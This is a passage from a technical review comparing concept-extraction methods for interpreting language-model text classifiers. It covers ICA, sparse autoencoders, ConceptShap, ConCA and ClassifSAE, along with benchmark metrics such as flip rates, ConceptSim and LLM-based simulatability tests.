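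*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) measured this effect in an image classifier with a six-dimensional hidden state. The pictures showed shapes with known properties, such as colour and size, and a score from 0 to 1 measured how well the directions matched these properties. ICA scored 0.65 when the properties were independent. It scored 0.31 when the floor and background colours were correlated, but 0.41 at the strongest correlation tested. The partial recovery makes sense because two properties that nearly always change together act like one.

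SAEs handle correlated concepts better, provided they have enough features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on artificial hidden states containing two concepts whose directions were at right angles. An SAE with two features learned both concepts correctly, whether they tended to occur together or separately. When the SAE had only one feature, that feature mixed the two concepts. If the second concept could occur only alongside the first, the feature contained about a quarter as much of the second concept's direction as of the first's. If the concepts tended to occur separately, the feature included the second concept's direction with a negative sign.

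Chanin and colleagues call this mixing "hedging". It happens because reconstructing two concepts badly can produce a smaller squared error than reconstructing one well. A stronger L1 penalty prevented hedging only for concepts that tended to occur together without one requiring the other. In the other two cases, the mixed feature was active no more often than a pure one, so the penalty did not discourage mixing.

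Hedging gets worse in small SAEs and absorption gets worse in large ones, so choosing a size means trading one problem against the other. Chanin and colleagues measured hedging in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 features to trained SAEs and checking whether the old decoder directions moved along the new ones. The effect was much stronger in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, but was still present at 65,536. Reconstruction error doesn't reveal the problem. In the artificial data of *SynthSAEBench* (2026), stronger correlations between concepts increased the share of variance that SAEs explained but slightly reduced how well their features detected the concepts.

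The objection that Zhao and colleagues raised applies to ConceptShap again when concepts are correlated. If business appeared in exactly the same texts as sport, (0, 1) would predict the answer as well as (1, 0).

Dense concepts, which are present in many texts, are mainly a problem for SAEs. If sport and business are each present in half of all texts, a quarter of texts contain both, and an SAE limited to one active feature gets all of those wrong. With an L1 penalty and a concept present in 90% of texts, the loss is lowest when the SAE puts the concept into the fixed offset and learns a feature for its absence, which is active in only 10% of texts. ICA doesn't have these problems, though its signal is weak for concepts present in around 21% of texts, as described earlier. ConceptShap isn't affected.

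ICA and SAEs both fail when the concepts are Gaussian. Suppose the two concepts were properties like length and formality, which every text has to some degree, and their strengths were independent Gaussians with the same variance. ICA would then return an arbitrary pair of axes. An SAE would find no sparse description, because neither strength is ever exactly zero, and it would need two features per concept to cover positive and negative values. ConceptShap would still find the first coordinate because the decision depends only on it, which is the clearest advantage of using the model's answers.

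A decision that depends on a rare concept is harder to classify. Suppose sport appears in only 0.1% of texts. An SAE with room for one feature would learn business, because leaving out sport adds just 0.001 to the average squared error, while leaving out business adds 0.1. Rarity makes a concept stand out in ICA, where sport would have an excess kurtosis of about 995. ICA should find sport if the sample contains enough examples and PCA hasn't discarded its dimension.

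ConceptShap can learn the rare concept too, since nothing else improves its predictions, but its completeness score would barely change. A set of concepts that always led to "other" would be right for 99.9% of texts, giving a completeness of 0.998 if random guessing counts as 50%. Even in the original example, with Sports at 9%, such a useless set would score 0.82. Yeh and colleagues' completeness for a single class is a better measure when explaining a rare label.

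### The assumptions side by side

| | ConceptShap | ICA | Standard SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training optimises | Prediction of the label, closeness to real inputs, low similarity between concepts | Non-Gaussianity of the activations | Reconstruction with few active features |
| Uses the decision | Yes | No | No (ClassifSAE does) |
| Maximum number of concepts | No fixed limit, usually few | Number of dimensions | No fixed limit, usually more than the dimensions |
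| Activations | Non-negative | Positive or negative | Non-negative |
| Decoder | Nonlinear | Linear | Linear |
| What makes the answer unique | No known guarantee | Independent concepts, at most one Gaussian, no more concepts than dimensions | Few enough active concepts for the overlap of their directions |

The last row describes ideal conditions. ICA's guarantee assumes enough data, and the condition for SAEs doesn't ensure that training finds the unique answer, as the differences between SAEs trained with different random seeds show.

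The type of decoder affects how easily one can divide credit for a decision among concepts. In the example, a country name lowers the first coordinate by 0.71 whatever else is in the text. Kůr and colleagues prove that contributions are fixed in this way whenever the decoder and the rest of the model are both linear. Adding a concept to an empty set then gives the same contribution as removing it from the full set, and the contributions add up to the reconstructed model's score. With a nonlinear decoder like ConceptShap's, the two calculations can give different results. Kůr and colleagues derive an upper bound on the resulting error, but in their test it was at least hundreds of times larger than the actual error, so it does little to show that the error is small.

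The table also treats SAEs as one method, although they differ in what they can detect. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that ReLU and JumpReLU features work best when a flat boundary separates texts with a concept from texts without it. Sport meets this condition in the example, since it is present exactly when the first coordinate is above about 0.15. A JumpReLU feature with that threshold would detect sport even alongside a country name, where ConceptShap's concept and the one-at-a-time SAE can both miss it. Country name meets the condition except in the text with all three concepts, whose hidden state lies in the middle of the states without a country name.

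Features in a TopK sparse autoencoder compete with one another, so the method assumes that concepts point at different angles. It also assumes that every concept needs the same number of features. This is doubtful for language models, which appear to store the days of the week in a two-dimensional circle, while other concepts need only one dimension.

All these methods treat a concept as a direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts this with methods that treat concepts as points and describe each hidden state as a weighted average of those points. In the small example, a point-based method could make (0, 0) a concept meaning "none of these", which a direction-based method can express only by leaving every concept inactive.

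### Concept Component Analysis

The small example simply assumes that concepts add up in the hidden state. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, try to derive this from how language models are trained, and to work out exactly what is being added. Their answer is the logarithms of probabilities. They imagine that hidden concepts, such as topic or tense, generate both a text and its next token. For a model that has learned to predict the next token, they show that the final hidden state is approximately

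h ≈ A × (log-probabilities of every value of every concept, given the text) + b,

where A is a fixed matrix and b a fixed offset. A yes-or-no concept contributes two numbers. If the text makes "sport" 99% likely, these are −0.01 for "present" and −4.6 for "absent".

The result depends on three conditions. The model's output vectors for different tokens must span the whole hidden-state space. The text must almost completely determine which concepts are present. Changing the next token must shift the probabilities of the concepts only slightly. Liu and colleagues tested the first two conditions on Pythia models, and both held reasonably well, especially in the larger models. Unlike ICA's theorem, their theorem allows the concepts to depend on one another.

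If the theory is right, standard SAEs penalise the wrong quantity. An SAE activation of zero means a concept is absent, but a log-probability of zero means it is certainly present. Pushing log-probabilities towards zero would therefore favour every concept being present. Liu and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty should apply to the probabilities instead, and that the ReLU in the encoder is unnecessary. They also object that SAE research does not define what a feature should measure, which makes it hard to tell whether a feature is correct.

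Their method, ConCA, replaces the ReLU with a normalisation step and applies the penalty to a smooth substitute for the exponential function, because the exponential makes training unstable. In practice this makes ConCA more like an SAE than the theory suggests, since the preferred substitute, SoftPlus, is nearly zero for very negative numbers and nearly equal to its input for large positive ones, much like a ReLU. When Liu and colleagues limited the range of the hidden states so that they could use the true exponential, it did slightly worse than SoftPlus. They take this as support for SoftPlus, but if the theory explained ConCA's success, one would expect the exponential to do at least as well.

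Liu and colleagues compared ConCA with three types of SAE, each with 32,768 features. For each of 27 concepts, such as singular and plural or male and female, they trained a linear classifier on pairs of words and matched its output to the most similar feature. The table gives the average correlation for three sizes of Pythia.

| Method | 70M | 1.4B | 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConCA, LayerNorm | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
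| ConCA, GroupNorm | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| ConCA, BatchNorm | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| SAE, p-annealing | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| SAE, TopK | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| SAE, BatchTopK | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The best versions of ConCA clearly do best, but the version with BatchNorm is no better than the p-annealing SAE, which uses a penalty rather than a fixed number of active features. The test probably also favours ConCA. The TopK SAE has 32 active features per token, so most of its activations are exactly zero and can't follow a classifier's graded output. Liu and colleagues also exponentiated both methods' activations before calculating the correlations. SAE theory gives no reason to do this, and it turns an activation of 10 into about 22,000, so a few large values can dominate the correlations.

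Other tests gave mixed support. On artificial data with five concepts that influenced one another, ConCA's correlation was 0.81 and the p-annealing SAE's was 0.64. When Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on a few examples from each of 113 datasets, ConCA's features often did better than SAE features, but the differences weren't statistically significant. ConCA did better on nearly all of the eight datasets whose test texts differed systematically from their training texts. The study didn't include ICA, which would have been a natural comparison because ConCA also tries to undo a linear mixture.

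The theorem doesn't solve the problem of uniqueness either. It describes what the mixture contains, but many sets of log-probabilities could produce the same hidden state. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether real models meet the conditions under which sparsity would single out one set. The theorem may also reveal little about a fine-tuned classifier. A model trained to answer with one of four digits has only four relevant output vectors, and the differences between them span at most three dimensions, whereas the first condition would require 2,048 in Pythia-1B.

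## The direct comparison on four text-classification tasks

Nobody knows which concepts a real classifier uses, so a comparison has to rely on indirect measures of concept quality. Le Bail and colleagues appear to be the only researchers who have compared ConceptShap, ICA and SAEs on language models. They also tested HI-Concept, which adds a reward to ConceptShap for concepts that affect the output, and ClassifSAE, their own SAE trained together with a classifier.

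### Models, tasks and concepts

The benchmark covers seven models. BERT-Base and DeBERTa-v3-Large use attention in both directions, while Pythia-410M, Pythia-1B, GPT-J, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct process text from left to right. The researchers fine-tuned the first five separately for each task. For Mistral and Llama, they used soft prompt tuning, which keeps the model's weights fixed and trains a few extra input vectors, placed before the text, to steer the model towards the task.

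| Dataset | What the model decides | Labels | Training texts | Test texts | Average words | Accuracy of the seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | Topic of a news story | 4 | 120,000 | 7,600 | 38 | 89–95% |
| IMDB | Sentiment of a film review | 2 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 234 | 81–97% |
| TweetEval Offensive | Whether a tweet is offensive | 2 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 23 | 77–83% |
| TweetEval Sentiment | Sentiment of a tweet | 3 | 45,600 | 14,300 | 19 | 65–73% |

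Every method worked on one hidden state per text. This state came from the second-to-last layer in the left-to-right models and from the layer just before the classification head in BERT and DeBERTa. The methods learned their concepts from the training texts, and the researchers measured the results on the test texts.

The comparison used 20 concepts from each method. ConceptShap, HI-Concept and ICA can be set to find 20. ClassifSAE gathers the information about the decision into a group of 20 features during training. The plain SAE, a TopK model with 10 active features per text, has no such group, so the researchers trained a logistic regression afterwards to pick 20 of its features. They then set all the other features of both SAEs to zero, so that only the 20 could affect the decision.

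The seven models and four datasets make 28 model-task pairs. The results for each pair come from a single random seed.

### Recovery accuracy

The first measure is the share of texts that keep their label when the hidden state h is replaced by its reconstruction ĥ:

recovery accuracy = (texts where f₂(ĥ) and f₂(h) give the same label) / (all texts).

High recovery accuracy is easy to achieve so close to the output, as ICA shows most clearly. To find 20 components, standard FastICA first uses PCA to reduce the hidden state to its 20 highest-variance directions. It then only rotates and rescales them, so its reconstruction is identical to PCA's. Averaged over the 28 pairs, this reconstruction kept 98.2% of labels. In Pythia-1B, 20 directions in the 2,048-dimensional hidden state were enough to keep over 99% of labels on three of the four tasks.

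By the remixing argument, any other rotation of those 20 directions would have scored the same, so recovery accuracy can't show that ICA found better concepts than PCA. It is more useful for checking that a method has kept the information behind the LLM's decision.

The plain SAE kept only 70.5% of Llama's labels on TweetEval Sentiment, and ConceptShap kept 82.7% of Pythia-1B's labels on TweetEval Offensive. Even 82.7% is weaker than it looks, because on a two-label task a reconstruction with no information could still keep at least half of the labels by always giving the more common one.

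### The conditional label-flip rate

The second measure is meant to show whether the model's answer depends on each concept. For concept j,

flip rate of j = (texts where j is active and removing it changes the label) / (texts where j is active).

"Removing" a concept here means ablating it. The researchers compare the resulting label with the label for the full reconstruction ĥ and average the rates over all the concepts.

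If "basketball" is active in 100 of 1,000 stories and removing it changes the label of 20, its conditional flip rate is 20%, but its global rate, over all the stories, is 2%. Le Bail and colleagues prefer the conditional rate because the global one undervalues concepts that matter a great deal in a few texts. Statisticians make the same distinction between a treatment's average effect on everyone and its average effect on the people who received it.

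The flip rate, the share of cases in which removing a concept changes the label, depends heavily on how many other concepts carry the same information. On AG News with DeBERTa, the average concept was active in 25.7% of texts for ConceptShap and 25.9% for HI-Concept, but the flip rates were 0.8% and 81.3%.

AG News has four equally common labels, so both methods may have found concepts close to the labels themselves. If five ConceptShap concepts all amount to "Sports", removing one leaves four that still indicate that label, but if HI-Concept has only one such concept, removing it removes the information needed to predict "Sports". A very high flip rate may then mean only that the concept restates the label, which is of little use as an explanation.

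Another possibility is that zeroing a concept produces a hidden state unlike any the model normally has. This is a particular concern for ConceptShap and HI-Concept, whose nonlinear decoders could produce almost any hidden state when a concept is missing. HI-Concept's causal loss rewards a large change even when the resulting state is unnatural. Unnatural states are less of a concern for SAEs, because most of their features are already zero for any given text.

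Counting label flips also misses changes in probability that leave the predicted label the same. An earlier version of the study, which covered four Pythia models on AG News and IMDB, reported both measures. For Pythia-1B on IMDB, removing a ConceptShap concept flipped fewer labels than removing an ICA component (1.3% compared with 2.3%) but changed the probabilities more (an average total variation distance of 0.032 compared with 0.024).

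### ConceptSim

The third measure, ConceptSim, is meant to show whether a concept stands for something a person could recognise. If the texts that activate a concept have something in common, they should resemble one another. Le Bail and colleagues designed it because studies with human judges are hard to reproduce and scores from a language model depend on the wording of the prompt.

For each concept, they first divide the test texts into active and inactive ones. Zero isn't always a good boundary, since SAE features can have small stray activations, so they fit two bell curves to the activations and use those to separate the groups. A small sentence encoder, a network trained to give similar texts similar vectors, then turns each active text into a vector e. The score is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of active texts:

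ConceptSim(j) = average of cos(e(a), e(b)) over all pairs a, b that activate j.

If three stories activate a concept and their pairwise similarities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, its score is 0.3.

To get one number for each method, the researchers weight each concept by its number of text pairs. A concept active in 1,000 texts has 499,500 pairs and one active in 100 texts has 4,950, so the larger concept counts about a hundred times as much. This weighting keeps many rarely active concepts, each with a handful of very similar texts, from outweighing a few broad and vague ones. The drawback is that one broad concept can outweigh many good narrow ones.

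A sentence encoder's output depends mostly on what a text is about, so ConceptSim gives higher scores to concepts that group texts by topic. This suits AG News, where the labels are topics, but it suits IMDB much less. The encoder may rate two reviews that complain about wooden acting, one of a war film and one of a romantic comedy, as less similar than a good and a bad review of the same war film. All 35 ConceptSim values for IMDB lie between about 0.29 and 0.31, although the methods' flip rates on the same dataset range from 0% to 59%. It is hard to believe that every method found equally coherent concepts in film reviews, so ConceptSim probably barely distinguishes between the methods on this dataset.

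ConceptSim also automatically favors concepts that are active in fewer texts, and ClassifSAE's training encourages such concepts. On average, ClassifSAE's concepts were active in 7–15% of texts, compared with 11–49% for ConceptShap's and 26–74% for HI-Concept's. Scores for the labels themselves would be a useful comparison, because a method whose concepts are no more coherent than "Sports" and "Business" hasn't added much to the model's answer.

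Automatic scores also call for caution for a more general reason. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights and found that common quality measures often didn't distinguish them from SAEs for trained models. They didn't test ConceptSim, but it could have the same weakness. Stories that share words give a network similar inputs whether or not it has been trained, so an untrained model might also yield concepts whose texts resemble one another.

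Le Bail and colleagues add a related metric, SentenceSim, which measures whether texts that share more of their five strongest concepts are more alike. In the earlier version, on Pythia-410M, texts that shared their strongest concepts were more alike with ClassifSAE than with ICA, ConceptShap or the plain SAE. But SentenceSim uses the same sentence encoder, so this result isn't independent support.

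### The results

The table gives the range over the seven models, after averaging each model's results over the four tasks. Film reviews are more alike to begin with than news stories, so the last column uses a standardised ConceptSim that puts the datasets on a common scale.

| Method | Recovery accuracy | Conditional flip rate | Standardised ConceptSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 93.6–99.8% | 2.4–3.7% | 0.01–0.06 |
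| ConceptShap | 89.2–98.0% | 0.5–6.6% | 0.19–0.39 |
| Plain SAE | 88.9–98.5% | 2.0–16.1% | 0.06–0.31 |
| ClassifSAE | 95.9–98.4% | 9.9–17.6% | 0.35–0.47 |
| HI-Concept | 98.3–99.7% | 7.3–33.8% | 0.06–0.20 |

ClassifSAE has the most coherent concepts overall, and removing them changes the label fairly often. Removing HI-Concept's concepts has a larger effect on average for every model except Llama, and the method keeps more of the labels, but its concepts are much less coherent. ICA keeps the labels well but does poorly on coherence and the effect of removing concepts.

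Le Bail and colleagues conclude that ClassifSAE improves both the causal effect and the interpretability of the concepts. The claim about causal effect holds against ICA, ConceptShap and, for most models, the plain SAE, but not against HI-Concept. ClassifSAE and HI-Concept each lead on flips in 14 of the 28 model-dataset pairs. HI-Concept's average is higher because of a few very large values, such as 81% for DeBERTa on AG News and 59% for GPT-J on IMDB, which are the ones most likely to reflect something other than good concepts.

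The claim about interpretability has better support. ClassifSAE is the most coherent method in 22 of 28 pairs. Four of those wins are on IMDB, three of them by less than 0.001. If we leave out IMDB, where ConceptSim is not very informative, ClassifSAE still wins 18 of 21.

The order of the other methods depends on the task. These are the flip rates in per cent, averaged over the seven models:

| Dataset | ICA | ConceptShap | Plain SAE | ClassifSAE | HI-Concept |
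|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 2.1 | 7.5 | 4.2 | 19.8 | 34.2 |
| IMDB | 2.6 | 0.7 | 5.6 | 10.4 | 29.2 |
| TweetEval Offensive | 2.5 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| TweetEval Sentiment | 5.2 | 5.2 | 10.1 | 14.3 | 14.0 |

Removing a ConceptShap concept has a clear effect on AG News and almost none on the two tasks with only two labels. On IMDB, the flip rate was exactly zero for three of the seven models. Duplicate concepts would explain this. With 20 concepts and two labels, each label could have ten concepts, and removing one of ten does little. The activation rates are consistent with this explanation. For most models, the average ConceptShap concept was active in 43–49% of reviews, close to the half that each label covers. The low flip rates may therefore be due to using too many concepts for a two-label task, so they don't show that ConceptShap's concepts are irrelevant to the model.

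ICA has a higher flip rate than ConceptShap in 19 of the 28 pairs, so its concepts matter more for most of these classifiers. ConceptShap's average over all 28 pairs is still slightly higher (3.4% compared with 3.1%), and most of that advantage comes from five models on AG News.

The plain SAE's results vary the most across models. Its average flip rate is 2% for BERT and Pythia-410M, 4% for Pythia-1B, 9% for GPT-J, 12% for Mistral and 16% for Llama. For Mistral, its flip rate is slightly higher than ClassifSAE's. At the same time, its coherence falls. On AG News, its raw ConceptSim is 0.13 for BERT and 0.07 for Llama, barely above ICA's 0.06.

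On Llama, the choice between a plain SAE and ConceptShap depends on which measure one trusts. The plain SAE has a flip rate of 16.1%, compared with 2.4% for ConceptShap, but its standardised ConceptSim is 0.07, against 0.39 for ConceptShap.

I would not read the plain SAE's 16% as a success. Its features for Llama were active in 36–45% of texts on average, so they were hardly specific concepts. Its highest flip rate, almost 29%, was on TweetEval Sentiment, where the reconstruction from 20 features kept only 70.5% of the labels. The reconstructed states may therefore lie close to the boundary between labels, where removing any feature can cause a flip.

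It isn't clear whether model size causes this pattern, because the two largest models are also the two that weren't fine-tuned. Fine-tuning probably makes the hidden state before the answer more specialised, which would make it easier for a regression to find 20 features that predict the decision. In a general-purpose model, the relevant information could be spread over many more features. If so, the plain SAE does poorly mostly because of the 20-feature limit.

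### Whether the comparison is fair

ICA's low flip rate is partly a result of how the benchmark counts active texts. An ICA activation is almost never exactly zero, so every component counts as active in every text, and its conditional rate is effectively its global rate. In the "basketball" example, an SAE feature active in 100 of the 1,000 texts would score 20% if it changed 20 labels, but an ICA component that changed the same 20 labels would score 2%.

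Removing a concept that is already at zero changes nothing, so multiplying a method's conditional flip rate by its activation rate gives a rough estimate of its global flip rate. For ClassifSAE on Pythia-1B and AG News, that is 22.1% × 8.1%, or about 1.8%, compared with 2.6% for ICA. By this estimate, ICA has a higher global flip rate than ClassifSAE in 24 of the 28 pairs.

This estimate means that the gap between 3% and 13% in the published flip rates can't be taken as evidence that ICA's components matter less. It doesn't prove that they matter more, because it is crude (the product of two averages isn't the average of the products) and because global rates favour broad concepts, as Le Bail and colleagues point out.

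A simple remedy would have been to compute the flip rates using the division that ConceptSim already requires, which sorts texts into active and inactive by each component's activations. This division does seem to have had some effect on ICA. ICA's ConceptSim on AG News varies from 0.061 to 0.066 across the seven models. If every text had counted as active, it would have been the same for all seven, because the score depends only on which texts are in the group.

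That is still very close to what one would expect from random groups of stories, and here too ICA may have been at a disadvantage. Each component has two sides. If one side responds to basketball and the other to trade disputes, and the division puts strong activations of both kinds in the same group, ConceptSim will give that group a low score even though each side is a good concept. Scoring each side separately would avoid this.

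The limit of 20 concepts also affects ICA differently from the other methods. The high recovery accuracy shows that the initial reduction by PCA usually preserves the decision, but it may lose the finer distinctions behind it, such as that between basketball and tennis within Sports. Liu and Han found ICA highly competitive with SAEs when using far more components on general text, so its weak results here may be due more to the set-up than to ICA itself.

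The methods also differ in whether they use the classifier's decisions. ConceptShap, HI-Concept and ClassifSAE train on predicted labels, while ICA and the plain SAE train only on hidden states. For the plain SAE, a regression that selects its 20 features partly makes up for this. ICA has no such step, though the researchers could have fitted several hundred components and used a regression to select 20. Comparing the methods as people would normally use them is reasonable for someone who wants to explain a particular classifier. But we can't tell from the results whether sparsity is a better assumption than independence, because the most successful sparse method also used the labels.

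The comparison of ClassifSAE with the plain SAE is more informative, because ClassifSAE adds only a classifier and a limit on how often features may be active. ClassifSAE does better on flips in 20 of 28 pairs and on ConceptSim in 24. Together with the separate tests of the two additions on Pythia-1B, these results are good evidence that the additions help.

The choice of settings is another possible source of bias. In the earlier version, the researchers chose settings to maximise causal effect and interpretability while keeping recovery accuracy above 90%. The benchmark measures these same qualities, so a method with more settings has more chances to improve its results. ClassifSAE had three loss weights to adjust, while ICA had almost nothing to adjust. For ConceptShap, the researchers fixed both weights at 0.1 and adjusted only the threshold, starting at 0.3 and lowering it in steps of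 0.05 until enough labels remained.

ConceptShap's closeness term pulls each concept towards its K nearest texts, and the earlier version's fixed setting of K = 64 looks too high for AG News. The batches held 128 texts, so a balanced batch has only 32 stories from each of the four categories, and the nearest 64 must come from at least two of them. The rule that Yeh and colleagues used would give K = 16. The larger value probably made ConceptShap's concepts broader than they needed to be.

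The same people designed ConceptSim and the winning method, ClassifSAE. Nothing suggests that they built the measure to favour their method, and similar measures based on cosine similarity have agreed well with human judgements in other work. But both are based on the idea that a good concept is narrow and shared by a small group of similar texts. A test by other researchers, with human readers and a measure chosen in advance, would be more convincing.

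The later version used a single seed, so small differences in its results are hard to trust. The earlier version averaged three seeds, and comparing the four model-task pairs that appear in both gives some idea of how much the results can vary.

| Flip rate (%) | ICA | ConceptShap | Plain SAE | ClassifSAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M, AG News: earlier / later | 2.3 / 2.5 | 10.1 / 10.0 | 1.3 / 2.3 | 17.2 / 18.7 |
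| Pythia-1B, AG News: earlier / later | 2.3 / 2.6 | 12.2 / 13.3 | 0.9 / 2.9 | 33.2 / 22.1 |
| Pythia-410M, IMDB: earlier / later | 2.4 / 2.1 | 0.8 / 0.0 | 0.3 / 0.2 | 5.2 / 16.5 |
| Pythia-1B, IMDB: earlier / later | 2.3 / 2.4 | 1.3 / 0.2 | 0.1 / 0.4 | 10.8 / 17.9 |

ClassifSAE comes first every time, so its lead over these three methods seems real. The size of the lead is much less certain, since ClassifSAE's flip rate on IMDB with Pythia-410M tripled from one version to the next. The increase could be due to chance, or to the researchers changing ClassifSAE's loss weights and fine-tuning the models again. Either way, a difference of a few percentage points on one dataset with one model means very little.

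### The basketball story

Le Bail and colleagues used two of the methods to examine the story that Pythia-1B had labelled World instead of Sports. For each method, they looked at the active concepts and used Integrated Gradients to trace each one back to the words that had activated it. Integrated Gradients changes the input gradually from a neutral starting point to the real text and adds up how much each word contributes to the activation along the way.

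ClassifSAE had three active concepts for this report on an Olympic basketball game. Two belonged to Sports, as expected, but the third was strongly active and linked to world events. It was activated by "(AFP) AFP", the credit of the news agency Agence France-Presse at the start of the report, rather than by "Lithuania" or "defeated". The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate the credit with World stories because it often appears in them.

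This is a much better explanation than "the model confused a match with a war", which a person might have guessed from the text. The list of concepts also adds to the label by showing that the model had detected that the story was about sport, but something irrelevant to the topic outweighed it.

HI-Concept was less helpful. For the same story, the researchers found that neither the words behind its four most active concepts nor the word clouds describing them gave meaningful insight into the mistake. This fits the benchmark results, where HI-Concept's concepts for Pythia-1B on AG News were active in nearly half of all stories, compared with 8% for ClassifSAE. A concept active in so many stories is hard to name and unlikely to respond specifically to an agency credit.

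However, ClassifSAE's explanation is only a plausible hypothesis. The activations show that the World concept was present, and the attributions suggest which words activated it, though the researchers warn that such attributions are noisy. Neither shows that the concept caused the answer. Two simple tests would settle this. One is to set the World concept to zero and see whether the label changes to Sports. The other is to delete "(AFP) AFP" from the story and rerun the original model, which has the advantage of not depending on the SAE.

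## Whether extracted concepts help an observer predict the model

Simulatability measures how well an observer who has seen an explanation can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. For example, if a news agency's credit pushes Pythia-1B towards the answer World, an observer who knows this should be able to predict some of the model's other mistakes, such as its answer to an AFP report on a tennis match.

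Recovery accuracy and flip rates test the concept directions, and ConceptSim tests the groups of texts that activate them, but none of these measures involves the concepts' names. Simulatability tests extraction and naming together, because a concept helps an observer only if the model uses it and its name is accurate. However, a low score doesn't show which step failed.

Early tests with people were discouraging. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) tested five explanation methods in two ways. In forward simulation, people study some explained examples and then predict the model's answers to new ones. In counterfactual simulation, they see a text with the model's answer and an explanation, and predict the answer to an altered version. For text, no method clearly improved both kinds of prediction. As *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) notes, participants in the forward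 test saw only 16 explained examples, which isn't many for learning how a classifier behaves.

### How ConSim works

Poché and colleagues designed *ConSim* to run forward simulation on concept explanations at a scale that would be too expensive with people. A language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, takes the observer's place as the simulator. A full test has three steps:

1. The simulator reads a description of the task and a list of concepts, with symbols for how strongly each one counts for or against each class.
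2. It reads 20 texts with the classifier's answers, in some versions along with the concepts that contributed to each answer.
3. It predicts the classifier's answers to 20 new texts, without any explanations.

The last step leaves out explanations because a list of active concepts could reveal the answer. The classifier got half of the 40 texts wrong, so a simulator that ignored the classifier and always gave the correct label would score about 50%.

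The list describes each concept by the words that activate it most strongly. Poché and colleagues measure a concept's importance for a class by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the class score, which is how fast the score changes as the activation changes. They show only concepts that account for more than 5% of the total importance for at least one class.

The study ran 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. The settings covered four datasets (short biographies labelled by occupation, two sets of film reviews, and tweets labelled by emotion), five classifiers based on DistilBERT, T5 and Llama 3 8B, and between 3 and 500 concepts.

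Scores on different datasets aren't comparable, so the ranking uses pairwise voting. It compares two methods only in settings that are otherwise identical, and counts a tie as half a win. A method beats another if it wins at least half of these comparisons, and its rank depends on how many others it beats.

### The original ranking

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) performed best. It approximates each hidden state as a sum of concept directions, each weighted by its activation, and allows no negative numbers in the hidden states, directions or activations. Concepts can therefore add to one another but never cancel out. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) explains that this encourages each concept to represent a recognisable part of the whole.

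The table gives each method's rank. "Raw neurons" treats every coordinate of the hidden state as a concept. SVD (singular value decomposition) is like PCA but doesn't subtract the average first.

| Dataset | NMF | SAE | ICA | Raw neurons | No explanation | PCA | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| IMDB reviews | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Rotten Tomatoes reviews | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
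| Tweets | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| All settings | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

NMF ranked first on every dataset, and SAEs and ICA tied for second overall. On IMDB, however, the simulator did better with no explanation than with SAE or ICA concepts. PCA and SVD did worse than no explanation on three of the four datasets, so a bad list of concepts can make the simulator's predictions worse.

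NMF won only on modified models. It can't handle negative numbers, which hidden states usually contain, so Poché and colleagues had to add a ReLU to DistilBERT and T5 and fine-tune them. On the three unmodified classifiers, where they couldn't run NMF, SAEs and ICA took the top two places. The two methods tied on DistilBERT, ICA led on Llama and the SAE led on T5.

The ReLU also helps raw neurons. It acts on each coordinate separately, so the rotation argument against reading single coordinates no longer applies. Raw neurons ranked first on the modified DistilBERT and second on the modified T5, but third or fourth on the unmodified models.

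This may explain why ICA did worse in a smaller experiment with three simulators (GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 1.5). NMF came first with all three, and ICA fell to fourth, below raw neurons. But the experiment is weak evidence against using ICA on an ordinary model, because it used only the two modified classifiers, where raw neurons have an advantage, and some of the differences between methods adjacent in the ranking weren't statistically significant.

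The naming method also affected the ranking. Poché and colleagues tried an alternative to word lists in which they asked OpenAI's o1 for possible concept names with example sentences, then gave each direction the name whose sentences activated it most. Word lists worked better overall. ICA fell from second with word lists to fourth with the o1 names, while the SAE rose from third to joint first. One possible reason is that word lists also cover a concept's negative side, whereas the o1 method uses only high activations and could miss an ICA component whose meaningful side is negative.

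The SAE was a basic one with an L1 penalty, and Poché and colleagues think their results probably underestimate what newer SAEs can do. They didn't test ConceptShap, so their ranking doesn't show how it compares with the other methods.

### What happened in the replication

In the original results, GPT-4o-mini, acting as the simulator, did about equally well with and without explanations when it could see the class names. Poché and colleagues suspected that it was classifying the texts itself and ignoring the concepts, so they also ran versions with the names hidden ("surgeon", for example, became "Class_0"). Explanations clearly helped in those versions.

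The same first author led a replication in September 2026, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues). It used a ready-made classifier for each of six datasets, with Qwen 3.5 9B as the main simulator. It also replaced NMF with Semi-NMF, which keeps the activations non-negative but allows negative numbers in the hidden states and directions. Barez and colleagues report that Semi-NMF can compete with SAEs in small tests, but large-scale comparisons remain limited.

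The methods still ranked in broadly the same order, with the SAE first, ICA and Semi-NMF also better than no explanation, and PCA and SVD near the bottom. But when the class names were visible, concept explanations generally raised scores by only one to three percentage points with Qwen, Gemma 4 12B and Phi-4, and they lowered scores with Llama 3.1 8B.

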